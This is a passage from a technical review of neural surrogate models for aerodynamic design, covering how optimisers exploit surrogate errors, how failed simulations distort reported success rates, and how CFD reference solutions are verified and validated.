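Minimising the upper end of the interval can't remove the problem completely, because the interval is itself a prediction, and the optimiser will tend to find shapes for which the upper end is too low. Yang and colleagues set the interval's width using training airfoils. On test airfoils it worked nearly as intended, with 6.9% of the true values above the upper end instead of 5%. It was less reliable on the thinnest airfoil, where some of the final designs had drag above the upper end and the average error was 8.1 counts.

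The surrogate searches needed 1,696 solver runs for each starting airfoil, mostly for the cruise flow, compared with 9,984 for the search with CFD alone. Building the database took more than 17,000 runs, so the approach saves runs overall only from the third optimisation onwards. Yang and colleagues calculated that the best airfoils from the pessimistic search achieved 93% of the reduction that the CFD search found.

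### R² along the path of a search

Yang and colleagues improved the search by making it more cautious. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* describes an experiment that suggests choosing better training shapes can also help. The researchers started from a simple symmetric airfoil at Mach 0.85 and tried to raise its lift-to-drag ratio from about 0.6 without letting the thickness exceed 12% of the length.

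They did this four times with the same kind of neural network and the same optimiser, changing only the surrogate's training airfoils. They then compared the surrogate's lift-to-drag ratio with the solver's for the shapes the optimiser had passed through, and calculated R² from those pairs.

| Training airfoils | R² along the path | Final ratio, surrogate | Final ratio, solver |
|---|---|---|---|
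| 50 existing airfoils, made for various purposes | 0.20 | 4.87 | 5.84 |
| 500 random variations of the starting airfoil, wide range | 0.33 | 6.43 | 6.62 |
| 500 random variations, narrow range tuned by an expert | 0.80 | 6.73 | 6.94 |
| 500 airfoils from a diffusion model | 0.96 | 8.26 | 7.72 |

The diffusion model was trained on the same 50 existing airfoils as the surrogate in the first row. The researchers constrained it to generate only airfoils that met the thickness limit, so its 500 shapes lay in the region that the optimiser was allowed to search. Many of the wide random variations, by contrast, were unrealistic, and training on them did little to help the surrogate predict the performance of useful shapes.

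With the wide random variations, the search reached a ratio of about 7.5 and then moved on to worse shapes. An engineer who saw only the surrogate's values would have had no reason to stop at 7.5. With the narrow variations, the search avoided this decline but stalled at 6.9, perhaps because the training shapes covered too small a range.

The three weaker surrogates underestimated the lift-to-drag ratio of their final designs, which seems to contradict the optimizer's curse. This may be because the optimiser minimised the squared drag coefficient minus the squared lift coefficient, plus penalty terms, rather than maximising the ratio directly. The search therefore favoured prediction errors that lowered this quantity, and such errors need not raise the predicted ratio.

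The best surrogate overrated its final design by 0.54, or 7%, despite its R² of 0.96. The values along the path run from 0.6 to almost 8, and such a wide spread raises R². If the values were spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.96 would correspond to a typical error of about 0.4, so a miss of 0.54 isn't surprising.

R² along the path is still much more relevant than R² on a test set because it covers designs the optimiser visited, but calculating it requires running the solver on those designs. The experiment is also small, as the researchers report one search for each training set, and they used a solver for flow without friction. They present the result as a comparison of ways to generate training data and say that the airfoils aren't finished transonic designs.

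### A wing section that XFoil could not solve

Some surrogates give a confidence value with each prediction. NeuralFoil is a neural network trained on tens of millions of runs of XFoil, an airfoil solver that is simpler than a RANS solver. Its confidence value lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the airfoil or flow condition becomes less like the training data.

Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, used NeuralFoil to design a small glider's wing together with the movements of its elevator, the control surface on the tail. One task was to land in the shortest distance. They gave each design a penalty based on where the glider touched down, how gently, and at what angle.

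Most shape optimisation fixes the flight conditions, but in Affinita and colleagues' glider study they depend on the manoeuvre, and the best manoeuvre changes whenever the wing does. Requiring high confidence under all possible conditions would rule out good wings because of conditions they never meet. The researchers therefore required a confidence of at least 0.6 only at the angles and speeds near the glider's current best flight path, and updated this set after every change to the wing.

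To find out whether the requirement mattered, they also ran the landing task without it:

| | Without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost (lower is better) | 160 | 192 |
| NeuralFoil's confidence | almost 0 | 0.97 |
| Median error against XFoil | 13%, where XFoil gave a result | 3.5% |

The surrogate estimated that the wing without the requirement was 17% better. That wing's thickness was 33% of its length, and its upper surface crossed its lower one, so nobody could have built it. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path. The 13% error covers only the remaining 8%, which are probably the easier points, so it is weak evidence of the error elsewhere.

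NeuralFoil returned a value for every one of these points because a neural network always produces an output, whereas a solver that fails to converge gives a warning. The only warning with the cost of 160 was the confidence value, which an engineer has to check or build into the search.

Affinita and colleagues applied the same confidence requirement to all the methods they compared and scored every final wing again with XFoil. Among the methods that produced valid wings from every starting shape, theirs had the lowest objective value on all three tasks. On the gliding task, the average distance rose from 24 to 60 metres, so a confidence requirement doesn't have to prevent large improvements.

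### How a ratio enlarges the error

A confidence limit stops the search from leaving the region where the surrogate's confidence is high, but the search may still end at the edge of that region. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports this for NeuralFoil. The benchmark contains 103 aerodynamic design tasks, from airfoils to cars and whole aircraft. Each task has a surrogate for the search, and most also have a more accurate program for checking the results.

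Fazliani and colleagues used an optimiser to maximise an airfoil's lift-to-drag ratio at a single flight condition. When they removed the constraints, it reached predicted ratios of 400 to 700 for shapes they call aerodynamically meaningless. NeuralFoil predicts the highest ratios for thin, strongly curved airfoils, for which its confidence is also lowest, so improving the score meant moving away from the training data.

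They then required a confidence above 0.90, along with limits on thickness, pitching moment and surface smoothness. With these constraints, NeuralFoil and XFoil differed by about 9% on the ratio of the best design, and by up to about 18% on some other designs the search explored. When the task was to minimise drag averaged over several conditions, they differed by at most 2.67% on the best designs.

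Fazliani and colleagues suggest the gap is larger because the designs lay at the edge of the region where NeuralFoil's confidence is high, and because dividing lift by drag amplifies errors.

Small drag errors have a large effect on the lift-to-drag ratio because drag is so much smaller than lift. An airfoil with a lift coefficient of 1.00 and a drag coefficient of 0.0060 (60 counts) has a ratio of 167. If a surrogate's drag is 5 counts too low, the ratio becomes 182, which is 9% too high. An error of the same size in the lift coefficient, 0.0005, would change the ratio by only 0.05%.

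Relative errors in lift and drag also combine in the lift-to-drag ratio. If the surrogate predicts lift 3% too high and drag 3% too low, the ratio is about 6% too high (1.03/0.97 ≈ 1.06), but if both are 3% too high, the errors cancel. A random sample of airfoils includes both cases, but an optimiser that maximises the ratio favours airfoils with overpredicted lift and underpredicted drag, so the errors tend to add up.

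The lift-to-drag ratio also rises increasingly steeply as the predicted drag falls. Drag that is 15% too low makes the ratio 18% too high, and drag that is 50% too low doubles it. At a lift coefficient of 1.00, a ratio of 400 to 700 means a predicted drag of only 14 to 25 counts. The optimiser's objective therefore becomes very large wherever the surrogate's predicted drag approaches zero.

Still, the division can't be the main reason for the 9% gap. NeuralFoil's average drag error against XFoil is 0.37% when the flow follows the surface. If its lift error were about as small, the ratio would be off by less than 1%. A 9% gap requires a combined lift and drag error of about 9%, so NeuralFoil must have been much less accurate on the best design than on an average airfoil.

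### Cars with almost no drag

The ShapeBench car task starts from a public collection of 12,000 simulated cars. A design is a set of 20 numbers, each within fixed limits, that stretch, tilt or shift parts of the body. The surrogate's average drag error is about 2.4%.

Every optimiser that Fazliani and colleagues tried found cars with very low predicted drag, and all of these cars had a rear end that drooped towards the road. One had a drag coefficient of 0.065, about a third that of the most streamlined cars on sale.

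All 20 of the car's numbers were within their limits, but 16 of them were within 5% of one end of the allowed range. If the numbers were chosen at random, each would have a 10% chance of being that close to an end, so on average two of the 20 would be. The chance of 16 or more is about 3 in 10 trillion. The 12,000 simulated cars had roughly random combinations of numbers, so almost certainly none of them resembled this one. With 20 numbers, a design can be within every limit and still be very far from all of the training data.

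Fazliani and colleagues built automatic checks to catch such designs. The car passed the checks on its limits and its aerodynamics, including a plausibility check that accepted any drag coefficient from 0 to 1.5. But it triggered all three geometry warnings, one of them for the number of parameters near their limits. A language model then reviewed these results and pictures of the car, and rated the car's physical credibility as low.

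Its first recommendation was to simulate the car, but ShapeBench has no solver for this task. The 12,000 simulations were run in commercial software under a restricted licence, and only the results are public. The true drag of the drooping car is therefore unknown, and the reasons to doubt the prediction are the car's shape and how implausible the predicted drag is.

For another ShapeBench task, simple theory is enough to judge the surrogate's predictions without running a solver. The task is to design a blended wing body, an aircraft whose fuselage and wings merge into one shape. When Fazliani and colleagues minimised total drag, every method produced a stubby aircraft with an aspect ratio (span squared divided by area) of about 1.0 and a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004. Their reference design had a drag coefficient of 0.027.

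Any wing of finite span has induced drag, which comes from producing lift. For a flat wing, the induced drag coefficient is at least C²/(πA), where C is the lift coefficient and A is the aspect ratio. The task required a lift coefficient of about 0.206, so the stubby aircraft's induced drag coefficient is at least 0.206²/(3.14 × 1.02), or 0.013. That is more than three times the total drag coefficient the surrogate predicted.

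Fazliani and colleagues then required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5. The predicted drag roughly doubled to between 0.006 and 0.007, but the new designs also sat at the limits of several parameters, and subtracting the induced drag left almost nothing. The constraint had moved the search to another corner of the design space where the surrogate was also wrong.

### Separating the effect of the search from other errors

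A large difference between surrogate and solver doesn't always come from the search. *3DID* (Hao, Zhu and Yang, 2025) generated cars with a diffusion model, simulated them with a solver, and reported the average drag coefficient of 64 cars for each method. For the best method, the average predicted drag coefficient was 0.2607, but the solver gave 0.3536, 36% higher.

Hao and colleagues also tested a version of the diffusion model that generated cars without trying to reduce drag. This makes it possible to see how large the gap is when nothing has been optimised:

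| Method | Predicted drag | Simulated drag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model without a drag objective | 0.2971 | 0.3944 | 0.097 |
| Diffusion model steered towards low drag | 0.2623 | 0.3766 | 0.114 |
| Steered, then refined by small changes to the shape | 0.2607 | 0.3536 | 0.093 |

The gap was already 0.097 without any optimisation, so something else must cause most of it. The generated cars may differ from the training cars in ways the surrogate misses, or the solver settings may differ from those used for the training data.

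The changes from row to row show the effect of the search. Steering lowered the predicted drag by 0.035 but the simulated drag by only 0.018, so about half of the predicted gain was real. The refinement lowered the simulated drag by 0.023, although the predicted reduction was only 0.002. Over the two steps, the simulated drag fell slightly more than predicted, even though the surrogate's drag values were about 0.1 too low throughout.

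## Failed and non-converged simulations in reported success rates

For some designs, the solver gives no result to compare with the surrogate's prediction. For one glider wing in the previous section, XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path. How researchers count such designs can change the reported success rate a lot.

### Why a run fails

Meshing is the first step that can fail. A common method starts with a mesh on the wing's surface and grows layers of cells outward from it. Where the surface curves inward, the growing lines can cross, producing cells with negative volume, which a solver can't use.

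Even on a good mesh, the iterations may diverge, meaning they move away from a solution. An overly large correction in one iteration causes a larger one in the next, until some cell has a negative pressure or density and the program stops with an error.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe an automated system that meshes and simulates aircraft with SU2, an open-source solver. In an early campaign of about 15,000 simulations, only about 13% converged. Flight conditions and aircraft size affected convergence more than solver settings did, and convergence became much less likely above about Mach 5.

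Other runs hit a time limit. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that search for better aircraft wings, allows 30 minutes for building a mesh and two hours for each flow condition. A run that would have converged in two and a half hours therefore counts as a failure, though it might have finished in time on a faster computer.

Some flows have no steady state. A stalled wing, for example, sheds vortices one after another, so its lift keeps rising and falling. A steady RANS solver solves for a single unchanging flow, so its outputs in these cases may oscillate however long it runs.

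Researchers treat such oscillations differently. Yang, Xia and colleagues reject a result if their measure of lift oscillation reaches 0.0005. Song, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Modeling of Car Drag Coefficient with Depth and Normal Renderings*, ran 300 iterations for every car and averaged the drag over the last 50, because the drag may fluctuate. The first study could therefore reject an oscillating flow that the second would include in its data.

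A few failures have nothing to do with the design. Ten of the WingBench evaluations failed because the grading service broke down before the simulation began, and one AI agent submitted the same wing five times during the outage. When Yang, Xia and colleagues later reran the five wings involved, three got a score, and one of these beat the best wing its search had found.

### Failures fall on the same shapes

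Failures in the WingBench records do not appear to be random. In 800 of the 809 cases in which the same wing went through the same task more than once, either all the runs produced a score or none did.

Each wing in the benchmark also needs results at three speeds. Among 3,845 requests with an acceptable mesh, about 21% of the single-speed runs failed. If the failures were independent, about half of the requests would have had at least one failed run. Only 32% did, so the failures must have clustered on certain wings.

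The failures also cluster on unusual shapes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Query-Time Framework for Transient 2D Pore-Scale Flow Prediction and Generative Design*, studied slow flow through porous materials such as rock. They tried to generate 1,000 random structures in each of eight bands of porosity, the share of the volume that is open space. After repeated attempts, their program failed to produce 394 of the 8,000 structures: 351 in the lowest band and 43 in the next. With so little open space, a random structure often has no path from one side to the other.

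Better designs can also be harder to simulate. When an AI agent that could write its own analysis code searched for high-lift wings in WingBench, 85% of its first four solver runs returned a score, but only 62.5% of its first 16 did. Over the same period, the average lift-to-drag ratio of its best wings rose from 27.8 to 29.8. The agent was apparently finding better wings in a region where the solver fails more often.

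Optimisers tend to move towards unusual shapes, for which simulations are more likely to fail. The designs whose simulations converge are therefore a biased sample of the designs that the optimiser proposed.

### What a design success rate of 95% counted

Du and colleagues ran the solver on 130 generated compressor blades, and 124 of the runs converged. They describe this as an "overall design success rate of approximately 95%". This rate is the share of runs that converged (124/130, or 95.4%), so a blade that converged at an efficiency of 0.80 when the target was 0.88 would count as a success.

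A design success rate should count the blades that met their targets within a set tolerance. Du and colleagues give no such count. If, for example, 112 of the 124 blades met the tolerance, the success rate across all 130 would be at least 86%. It would be at most 91%, if all six missing blades would also have met the tolerance.

The result also depends heavily on the tolerance. In the ten-blade test, all four blades that Du and colleagues' system recommended are within 2% of every target, three are within 1%, and none is within 0.5%.

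Besides meeting the aerodynamic targets, each of the four blades had to keep its highest stress below the yield strength of the material. The system calculated peak stresses of about 4 to 15 GPa, but the titanium alloy that Du and colleagues mention as an option yields at roughly 0.9 GPa. Either the stress calculation contains an error, perhaps in the units, or none of the four blades would survive. All four would still count as successes under the definition used for the 95% figure.

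Six failures in 130 are few, but they could matter if they were concentrated at one design target. Ten of the blades were designed for the highest efficiency target. If all six failures were among those ten, only 40% of the designs for that target would have produced a result, and the overall rate would still be 95%.

### Leaving failures out of the errors but not out of the count

Du and colleagues were right to leave the six failed runs out of R² and nRMSE. A run that hasn't converged may report an efficiency of 0.6 or 1.3, neither of which is a valid estimate of the blade's efficiency. Suppose the 124 converged blades have an RMSE of 0.005, and the six failed runs have efficiencies that are off by 0.2. Including them would raise the RMSE to 0.043, almost nine times as high, but the increase wouldn't measure the surrogate's accuracy.

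The success rate is different, because an engineer who asks for a blade and gets one that the solver can't handle has not received a usable design. The failed designs therefore belong in the denominator. The two parts multiply:

success rate over all designs = delivery rate × success rate among delivered designs

The delivery rate is the share of proposed designs for which the solver returns a usable result. In the example above it is 124/130, or 95.4%, and multiplying it by 90% gives 86%. If the goal is the best possible performance rather than a set target, the second number is the conditional quality, the average performance of the designs that the solver could evaluate.

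Error statistics need a warning when many simulations fail, because they describe the surrogate's accuracy only on designs whose simulations succeeded. The surrogate may be much less accurate on the others.

### 4,009 requests without a score

Most of the designs in WingBench fail. Its wings follow the format of SuperWing, a public dataset. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026) reports that SuperWing contains 28,856 solutions for 4,239 wings, each simulated at up to eight conditions. WingBench represents each wing as 38 numbers and scores it by its lift-to-drag ratio at a fixed lift, combined over three speeds between Mach 0.785 and 0.853. A wing gets no score if its simulation fails at any of the three speeds.

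Each search could use up to 4,096 predictions from a surrogate, which take about a second each, and 32 solver evaluations, which averaged about 30 core-hours. Across all searches, 4,009 of 6,629 solver requests returned no score:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Score returned | 2,620 | 39.5% |
| Mesh failed the quality check | 557 | 8.4% |
| Mesh program stopped without a mesh | 2,173 | 32.8% |
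| Flow simulation timed out or stopped with an error | 1,251 | 18.9% |
| Other | 28 | 0.4% |

About two thirds of the failures happened before the solver computed any flow. Most of the mesh programs that stopped had crashed, typically after about two minutes. The counts include repeated requests for the same wing, so they cover fewer than 6,629 different wings.

Yang, Xia and colleagues report delivery and conditional quality separately. For five numerical search methods, they asked whether the wing that each search finally recommended got a valid score, and how good that score was. They ran each method ten times per task. These are the results for a medium lift coefficient of 0.41, which they call nominal load:

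| Method | Searches that delivered a wing | Average lift-to-drag ratio of delivered wings |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the surrogate, then simulate the 32 best designs | 4 of 10 | 33.22 |
| Same search, but solver results decide which stored design to simulate next | 4 of 10 | 33.22 |
| Same type of search, but solver results change which new designs it proposes | 10 of 10 | 33.04 |
| Differential evolution, with solver results changing the proposals | 10 of 10 | 31.09 |
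| Search with the solver only, without a surrogate | 7 of 10 | 17.00 |

Someone who looked only at the last column would choose one of the first two methods. Both are limited to a fixed archive of designs that the surrogate rated highly, and about three quarters of their solver runs failed. The third method used its failed runs to redirect its search. It produced a wing every time, though its wings were 0.5% worse on average.

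The size of this advantage depends on what an engineer does after a failed search. If the engineer then uses an existing wing with a ratio of 25, the archive methods give 0.4 × 33.22 + 0.6 × 25 = 28.3 on average, compared with 33.04. They would have the higher average only if the existing wing's ratio were above 32.9, and then there would be little reason to search.

With only ten searches per method, the delivery rates are uncertain. The 95% interval is 12% to 74% for a rate of 4 in 10, and 69% to 100% for 10 in 10. The evidence is stronger when all three lift levels are combined, where the method that changed its proposals had a delivery rate 57 percentage points higher than either archive method (95% interval 37 to 77). At the lowest lift, neither archive method delivered a wing in ten searches, so their conditional quality is undefined.

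### Predicting which designs will fail

An obvious remedy is to train a model to predict failures and avoid them. Yang, Xia and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on the records of SuperWing's attempts to simulate 4,544 wings. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing design than to a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

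| Test wings | AUC |
|---|---|
| Held-out wings from the same records | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| The most extreme 15% of wings, after training on the rest | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| 3,840 wings proposed by the search methods | 0.41 to 0.75, depending on lift and classifier |

The classifiers were mediocre on ordinary wings and often no better than guessing on the wings the searches proposed. At the lowest lift, where the archive methods failed every time, the AUCs were 0.41, 0.50 and 0.52. Part of the drop may come from a change in what counts as failure, because the classifiers were trained on SuperWing's flight conditions and the benchmark uses different ones.

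Learning during the search worked better. The method in the third row of the table above started with only 62 earlier solver results and, after every run, updated its estimate of where failures occur. At nominal load, 77% of its solver runs returned a score, compared with 26% for the method that did not use its results.

Grosvenor and colleagues report that one of their models predicted a 90% chance of convergence for a simulation that then diverged. They conclude that the model's inputs don't yet capture some of the conditions that cause failure.

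### A failed run is a limit of the pipeline

Yang, Xia and colleagues state that a failed simulation doesn't show that a wing is physically impossible. To test this, they repeated the meshing step for 1,913 distinct shapes that had failed it. The original script and settings, which build the mesh in 81 layers, produced an acceptable mesh for only one shape. Using 129 layers produced one for 605 shapes (32%).

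The flow was not simulated on those 605 meshes, so some of the wings might still fail at that stage, and nobody knows how good the wings are. But a third of the shapes that the benchmark counted as unmeshable needed only a different setting.

Among the numerical methods, 954 evaluations built a mesh and attempted all three speeds but received no score. In 375 of them, two of the three speeds gave a valid result.

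Yang, Xia and colleagues report a success rate of 34% to 54% for the numerical methods' solver runs. The lower figure is the share of runs that returned a score. The upper figure is what that share would have been if every run that hit a time limit had succeeded, since time limits caused 31% of the failures. Researchers can report a range like this whenever they know why their runs failed.

The GURU results show how much the pipeline matters. Grosvenor and colleagues used the same solver in three versions of their system, all on aircraft shapes that the system hadn't seen before:

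| Version | Runs that converged |
|---|---|
| Earlier mesh program, predicted settings | 0.75% |
| New mesh program, random settings | 39% |
| New mesh program, settings chosen by trained models | 74% |

The earlier mesh program failed on 78.5% of the cases, and the new one failed on about 2%. An engineer who treated the earlier program's failures as bad designs would have rejected most of the aircraft.

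The last row comes from 100 runs, each attempted once. Grosvenor and colleagues report that 92 runs went through every stage without a failure and that 74 converged. The other 18 completed runs produced output that never met the convergence criterion. Counting all completed runs as successes would have raised the rate from 74% to 92% without improving any simulation. The researchers didn't record how many different aircraft the 100 runs covered.

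### Both denominators in one study

Wang and colleagues give enough numbers to calculate the success rate either way. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model to propose porous structures for 18 targets. A structure met its target if its porosity was within 0.03, its permeability (how easily fluid passes through) within 20%, and its tortuosity (how winding the flow paths are) within 10%.

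Each model generated 256 structures per target. The surrogate then picked the six most promising for each target, and a solver checked them. For comparison, the solver also checked randomly chosen structures. This table adds the rate over all simulated designs to the two that Wang and colleagues report:

| Designs | Passed the solver's checks | Met target, among those that passed | Met target, among all simulated |
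|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, chosen by surrogate | 101 of 108 | 72% | 68% |
| GAN, chosen at random | 101 of 108 | 23% | 21% |
| Diffusion, chosen by surrogate | 108 of 108 | 10% | 10% |
| Diffusion, chosen at random | 104 of 105 | 1% | 1% |

Among the GAN's best designs, 73 of 101 succeeded if rejected runs are excluded, and 73 of 108 if they are included. The abstract gives the higher rate but labels it "conditional design success", and the paper lists the rejected runs next to it, so readers can calculate the lower rate.

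Convergence is a poor measure of success. All 108 of the diffusion model's chosen designs passed the solver's checks, but only 11 met their targets. By the definition that gave the compressor blades a 95% success rate, the diffusion model would score 100% and the GAN 94%, although the GAN met almost seven times as many targets.

Even the 108 of 108 figure excludes structures with no open path from one side to the other. The program removed them before the surrogate ranked the rest, so they were never simulated. Only 55% of the diffusion model's structures had an open path, compared with 98% of the GAN's.

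### Training sets without the failures

Training data for surrogates also leaves out failures. Song and colleagues started with 7,497 car shapes from a public collection and selected 2,474 by hand, because many of the others had holes in their surfaces. They made a wider or narrower copy of each, bringing the total to 4,948. OpenFOAM, an open-source solver, returned a drag coefficient for 4,535 of them. The dataset excludes the other 413, about 8%.

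A surrogate trained on the 4,535 cars has no examples of cars that the solver couldn't handle. It still returns a drag coefficient for such a car, based on the cars it was trained on. The effect on accuracy depends on which cars dropped out, and Song and colleagues don't describe them. Their surrogate was least accurate at the extremes. Its average error was between 0.02 and 0.03 for most of the drag range, but 0.218 for the cars with the highest drag, which they attribute mainly to a shortage of such cars. If the 413 missing cars were mostly unusual ones, losing them would have made the shortage worse.

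The SuperWing dataset also leaves out failures, keeping only the 4,239 of 4,544 wings for which at least one simulation succeeded. Eight solutions for each of those wings would make 33,912, but the dataset has 28,856, about 15% fewer. Failed runs may account for some of the difference. Yang, Xia and colleagues found that the surrogate trained on such data often predicts high scores for wings in regions where the solver is unreliable.

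Discarding failures also wastes information. Grosvenor and colleagues keep every failed run as a training example, along with its shape, mesh quality and solver settings. Settings selected using models trained on these records raised convergence from 39% to 74%.

### Hidden constraints

Designs whose simulations fail violate what Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, call a hidden constraint, meaning one that the optimiser doesn't explicitly know about. It typically shows up when a simulation crashes. A limit on a wing's thickness is a known constraint, because the engineer specifies it and the optimiser can check it before running anything, but nobody can specify in advance which wings will crash the mesh program.

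The simplest example is a simulation that takes the logarithm of an input x. If the problem statement includes the constraint x > 0, the optimiser never tries invalid values, which it could otherwise identify only by running simulations that crash.

Hidden constraints are hard to work with because a crash is a yes-or-no result. If a design exceeds a weight limit by 2 kg, the optimiser can use that figure to determine how much weight to remove, but a crash gives no indication of how far the design is from one that works.

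It helps to record why a simulation failed. Le Digabel and Wild classify a constraint as known if the program returns a documented error code or reports that a specific numerical method didn't converge, and as hidden if the failure is unexplained. A partial result can also show how badly a simulation failed. For example, a simulation that should run for ten seconds of physical time but stops after seven falls short by three seconds.

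They also warn that a violation may go undetected by both the optimiser and the engineer, because a solver that stops after a fixed number of iterations returns a drag value whether or not the flow has settled.

### A count for each stage

Most of these problems disappear if researchers report how many designs remain after each stage. The table shows these counts for Du and colleagues' compressor blades and the porous structures from Wang and colleagues' GAN.

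| Stage | Compressor blades | Porous structures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 130 | 4,608 |
| Valid shape | no count | about 4,521 with an open path |
| Chosen for simulation | 130 | 108 |
| Meshed | no count | not needed, the solver uses the image's pixels |
| Converged | 124 | 101 |
| Within tolerance | no count | 73 |

A shape is valid if someone could build it, meaning that its surfaces don't cross and it stays within the stated limits. Researchers should also give the criteria for the last two rows, which are the convergence test, any time limit and the tolerance for each target. They should choose the tolerance before they see the results, because almost any set of designs can count as successful if the tolerance is loose enough.

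When a surrogate picks the candidates, the table should list the number chosen for simulation in its own row. Of 108 simulated porous structures, 73 met their targets, but these 108 were the six per target that the surrogate ranked highest. Of 108 structures picked at random from the same GAN, 23 met their targets.

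## How accurate the CFD reference is

A surrogate trained on a solver's results also learns the solver's errors. If the solver predicts an efficiency of 0.872 for a blade and a rig test measures 0.865, a surrogate that copies the solver perfectly also predicts 0.872. Its R² against the solver is 1 and its fidelity gap is zero, but its prediction is still 0.007 too high, and more training data from the same solver won't reduce that error.

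### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a solver solves its equations accurately, and validation checks that those equations describe the real flow. Verification has to come first because two errors can cancel. A mesh that is too coarse might add 10 drag counts while a poor turbulence model removes 10, and the result would match the wind tunnel measurement despite both errors.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) published a guide to CFD verification and validation in 1998. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed in 2009 with its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer*, usually known as V&V 20, which divides verification into two tasks. Code verification tests the program on a problem with a known answer, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular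 simulation.

Few flows have known solutions, so testers often make one up. They choose formulas for the velocity and pressure and work out which extra terms would make those formulas an exact solution of the equations. They then run the program with these terms added. As the mesh gets finer, the program's error should shrink at the rate expected for its numerical method.

For validation, V&V 20 starts from the difference between the simulated value S and the measured value D:

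E = S − D

This difference also contains the mesh error, the effect of uncertain inputs such as the air speed, and the measurement error. The standard combines the uncertainties from these three sources:

U_val = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_D²)

The error of the equations themselves, called the model error, then lies between E − U_val and E + U_val. Suppose a solver gives a wing 251 drag counts and the wind tunnel gives 240. If the three uncertainties are 1.25, 4 and 2 counts, U_val is 4.6 counts, and the model error is between 6 and 16 counts. If the tunnel had measured 248, the difference of 3 counts would be smaller than U_val, and the model error could be zero.

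This result applies only to the measured case. Hills (2010) explains in *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation* that the standard covers a specified quantity at a specified validation point, with the simulation set up to match the experiment. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) add in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure estimates the model error and isn't a pass/fail test. A solver's measured error on a prototype blade is therefore only indirect evidence about its error on a generated blade with a different shape.

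NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the domain of validation as the set of inputs for which a model's results compare favourably with a referent, meaning the data or knowledge used for comparison. An optimiser can leave this domain just as it can leave the range of the surrogate's training data.

NASA defines validation in terms of the real world, but it also allows comparison with a higher-fidelity simulation. The word "validated" in a surrogate paper can therefore mean a comparison with wind-tunnel data or only with a solver.

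Standards for learned models are still being developed, so for now engineers have to adapt those written for solvers. A revised NASA handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the agency's standard to AI models. ASME's list of published standards (2026) includes none on machine learning, although ASME has a subcommittee on the subject, VVUQ 70. Kaizer, who chairs ASME's subcommittee on AI, presents one way to judge learned models in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*.

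### Estimating the mesh error

Richardson extrapolation estimates the mesh error by running the same case on several meshes. It relies on the fact that, once the cells are small enough, the error is roughly proportional to a power p of the cell size. The power p is called the order of accuracy. Here is an invented wing on three meshes, each with cells half the size of the previous one:

| Mesh | Drag in counts | Change from previous mesh |
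|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 266 | |
| Medium | 254 | −12 |
| Fine | 251 | −3 |

1. The second change is a quarter of the first. The observed order is p = ln(12/3)/ln 2 = 2, so halving the cell size divides the error by four.
2. If the pattern continues, further halvings would change the drag by 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and so on. These add up to 3/(2² − 1) = 1 count.
3. The estimate for an infinitely fine mesh is therefore 250 counts, and the three meshes are too high by 16, 4 and 1 counts.

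The estimate is uncertain, so engineers multiply the remaining error by a safety factor and report the result as the grid convergence index (GCI). Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, use a factor of 1.25 if the observed order is within 10% of the theoretical order, and 3 otherwise. For this wing, the GCI is 1.25 counts.

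If the three values had been 269, 257 and 251 counts, the changes would be 12 and 6, and the observed order would be 1. The remaining error would be 6 counts and, with a safety factor of 3, the GCI would be 18 counts. The fine mesh gives 251 counts in both cases, but the uncertainty is 14 times larger in the second. If the drag had fallen and then risen, the formula would involve the logarithm of a negative number and give no estimate.

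In three dimensions, halving the cell size multiplies the number of cells by eight, so few groups have the computing power to run thousands of training simulations on the finest mesh. If a group runs them all on the medium mesh, its surrogate learns to predict 254 counts of drag for this wing. A test set from the same mesh has the same error, so R² doesn't measure it.

The mesh error can also change the ranking of wings, because a wing with a strong shock wave usually needs a finer mesh than one without.

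### Turbulence models and the spread between codes

The estimate of 250 counts in the example still contains the error of the turbulence model, which no amount of mesh refinement can remove.

The AIAA's Drag Prediction Workshops ask many groups to simulate the same aircraft to see how much the choice of turbulence model and code matters. *The CFD Drag Prediction Workshop Series* (Levy, 2013) reports 57 sets of results from 22 organisations for the fifth workshop. Participants received a common family of six meshes for a wing and fuselage. In the version made of regular blocks, the meshes ranged from 0.64 million to 138 million cells. The finest mesh had 216 times as many cells as the coarsest, and its cells were one-sixth the size in each direction, so the mesh error of a second-order method should be about 1/36 as large.

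Because the entries used common meshes, the remaining differences come mainly from the turbulence models, the numerical methods and the users' settings. Morrison's *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Fifth AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* treats the exercise as an "N-version test", in which each entry is an independent attempt at the same calculation. The scatter of the entries then indicates how much a drag value depends on who computed it. For example, if the entries had a standard deviation of 8 counts, two randomly chosen entries would typically differ by 8 × √2, or about 11 counts. A surrogate trained on only one of the two codes would reproduce that code's drag values, and its training data would not show the difference.

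Low scatter between the codes in the test is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because they all solve RANS equations and can share an error, just as nine surrogates trained on the same simulations can.

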